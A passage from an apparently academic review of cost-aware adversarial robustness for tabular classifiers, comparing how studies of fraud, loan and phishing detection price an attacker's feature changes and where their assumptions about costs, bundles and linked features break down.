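The attack did not reduce the forests' performance on the first two datasets, which suggests that merging embeddings had removed nearly every distinction an attacker could exploit within their budget. Merging randomly chosen embeddings did not give this protection.

### Guessed prices

A bank has to guess at costs that fraudsters know. Kireev and colleagues reply that every definition of robustness needs such a judgement, since someone also has to choose ε for a p-norm. They add that the bank needs only a lower bound on the costs, because a model that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs.

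The reply is right but incomplete. A very low bound on cost makes every change nearly free, and the bank might then do better to drop the features. The bank also has to estimate the attacker's budget and gain, and overestimating them is safer than underestimating them. Kireev and colleagues name these assumptions as the main limitation of their work, and their 2023 paper does not cover wrong prices.

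*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) handles the uncertainty by testing how far its results depend on it. It studies models that detect phishing websites from 30 features, each coded as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. It scores changes to these features by time and effort instead of money. A change that takes up to a day counts as 1 unit per step, while one that takes weeks, such as building up web traffic, counts as 4. An exact search then finds the way to disguise each site that takes the fewest units.

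The median attack cost was 2 for all four types of model, enough to change one low-cost feature from suspicious to legitimate. Three low-cost features accounted for 82% to 96% of the edits. Changing every feature's cost at random by up to 20% left the median at 2, and so did doubling or halving the high costs. An error in one feature's cost mattered more when most attacks relied on the same feature. In a model with eight features, moving the site's security certificate into the next cost group raised the median from 2 to 3.

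Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features governs robustness, not the complexity of the model, but their test suggests that the model matters too. When they quadrupled the costs of the lowest-cost features, fully cleaning one of them cost 8, compared with 6 for a feature in the middle group. The same three features still received the most edits, presumably because the model relied on them heavily.

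Another option is to train for a range of possible costs. This idea comes from research on strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) gives worst-case guarantees for every cost function in a chosen set, but no guarantee if the true cost function is outside that set. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm that chooses its classifier in two stages, where the range of possible costs depends on the firm's decisions.

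### Bundles, linked features and fixed gains

The search and the defence both assume that the cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its changes. The main alternative in earlier work was a separate limit for each feature. Chen and colleagues allowed larger changes to features that are cheap to change and smaller changes to expensive ones, with different limits for increases and decreases. Their best model raised the total cost of evading a Twitter spam detector 10.6-fold. But with separate limits, the attacker can change every feature at once at no extra cost, as with ℓ∞. Kireev and colleagues argue that adding up the costs is more realistic, because each further change adds to the attacker's cost.

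But attackers can also buy changes in bundles. Someone who buys an established Twitter account gets its age, likes and retweets in one purchase. Suppose a forged employment file costs $150 and changes an applicant's occupation, type of employer and type of income. The HomeCredit prices for those three changes add up to $300, so a bank that trained its model against a $200 attacker would not have prepared for this one. The sum is no longer a lower bound on the attacker's cost, which undermines the reply about guessed prices. The general definition of cost doesn't require addition, and a graph could include an edge for each bundle.

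For simplicity, Kireev and colleagues treated the changeable features as independent, and they said they avoided features that depend on each other. Their HomeCredit list doesn't quite fit that description. Judging by the feature names, three of the features record whether an applicant's registered region differs from the region of residence, whether it differs from the region of work, and whether the regions of residence and work differ from each other. If two of these regions differ, the third must differ from at least one of them, so a record can't have only one of the three features true. When all three regions match, changing any one of these features alone therefore produces an impossible record.

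In principle, the attack can exclude such records, since it searches only the set that the analyst defines as feasible. But if each edge changes only one feature, the search could then never leave the state where all three regions match. It would need edges that change two features at once, as happens when an applicant moves house.

A further assumption is that the attack can't change the gain, which rules out a fraudster who raises the payment from $200 to $2,000. Kireev and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker raise the amount at a cost of $1 per extra dollar. The results against undefended models hardly changed, which was almost guaranteed because each extra dollar of gain cost a dollar. For models with utility-bounded training, however, stronger training no longer gave consistently better protection.

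### Norm budgets in recent financial research

Recent research on financial models often mentions costs without pricing the attacker's changes. *CaFA* calls its attacks cost-aware but measures cost as distance rather than money. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) does use money, but to measure the lender's losses. Attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 raised the expected loss on a loan portfolio by about 5%. This figure helps a bank decide how much to spend on defence, but it doesn't show whether anyone would find the attack worthwhile.

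*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling a real attacker by freezing features that applicants and fraudsters can't edit, such as credit-bureau records. On Lending Club loans, an ordinary attack followed by a validity check left an average of 3.7 valid records that fooled the model. An attack that enforced the freeze and a rule linking each loan's terms to its monthly payment averaged 2,832.3.

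However, Zeng and colleagues kept an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on one-hot encoded data, which excludes every valid category switch. Both groups used IEEECIS, where that budget rules out switching to a new email domain, a change Kireev and colleagues priced at 20 cents.
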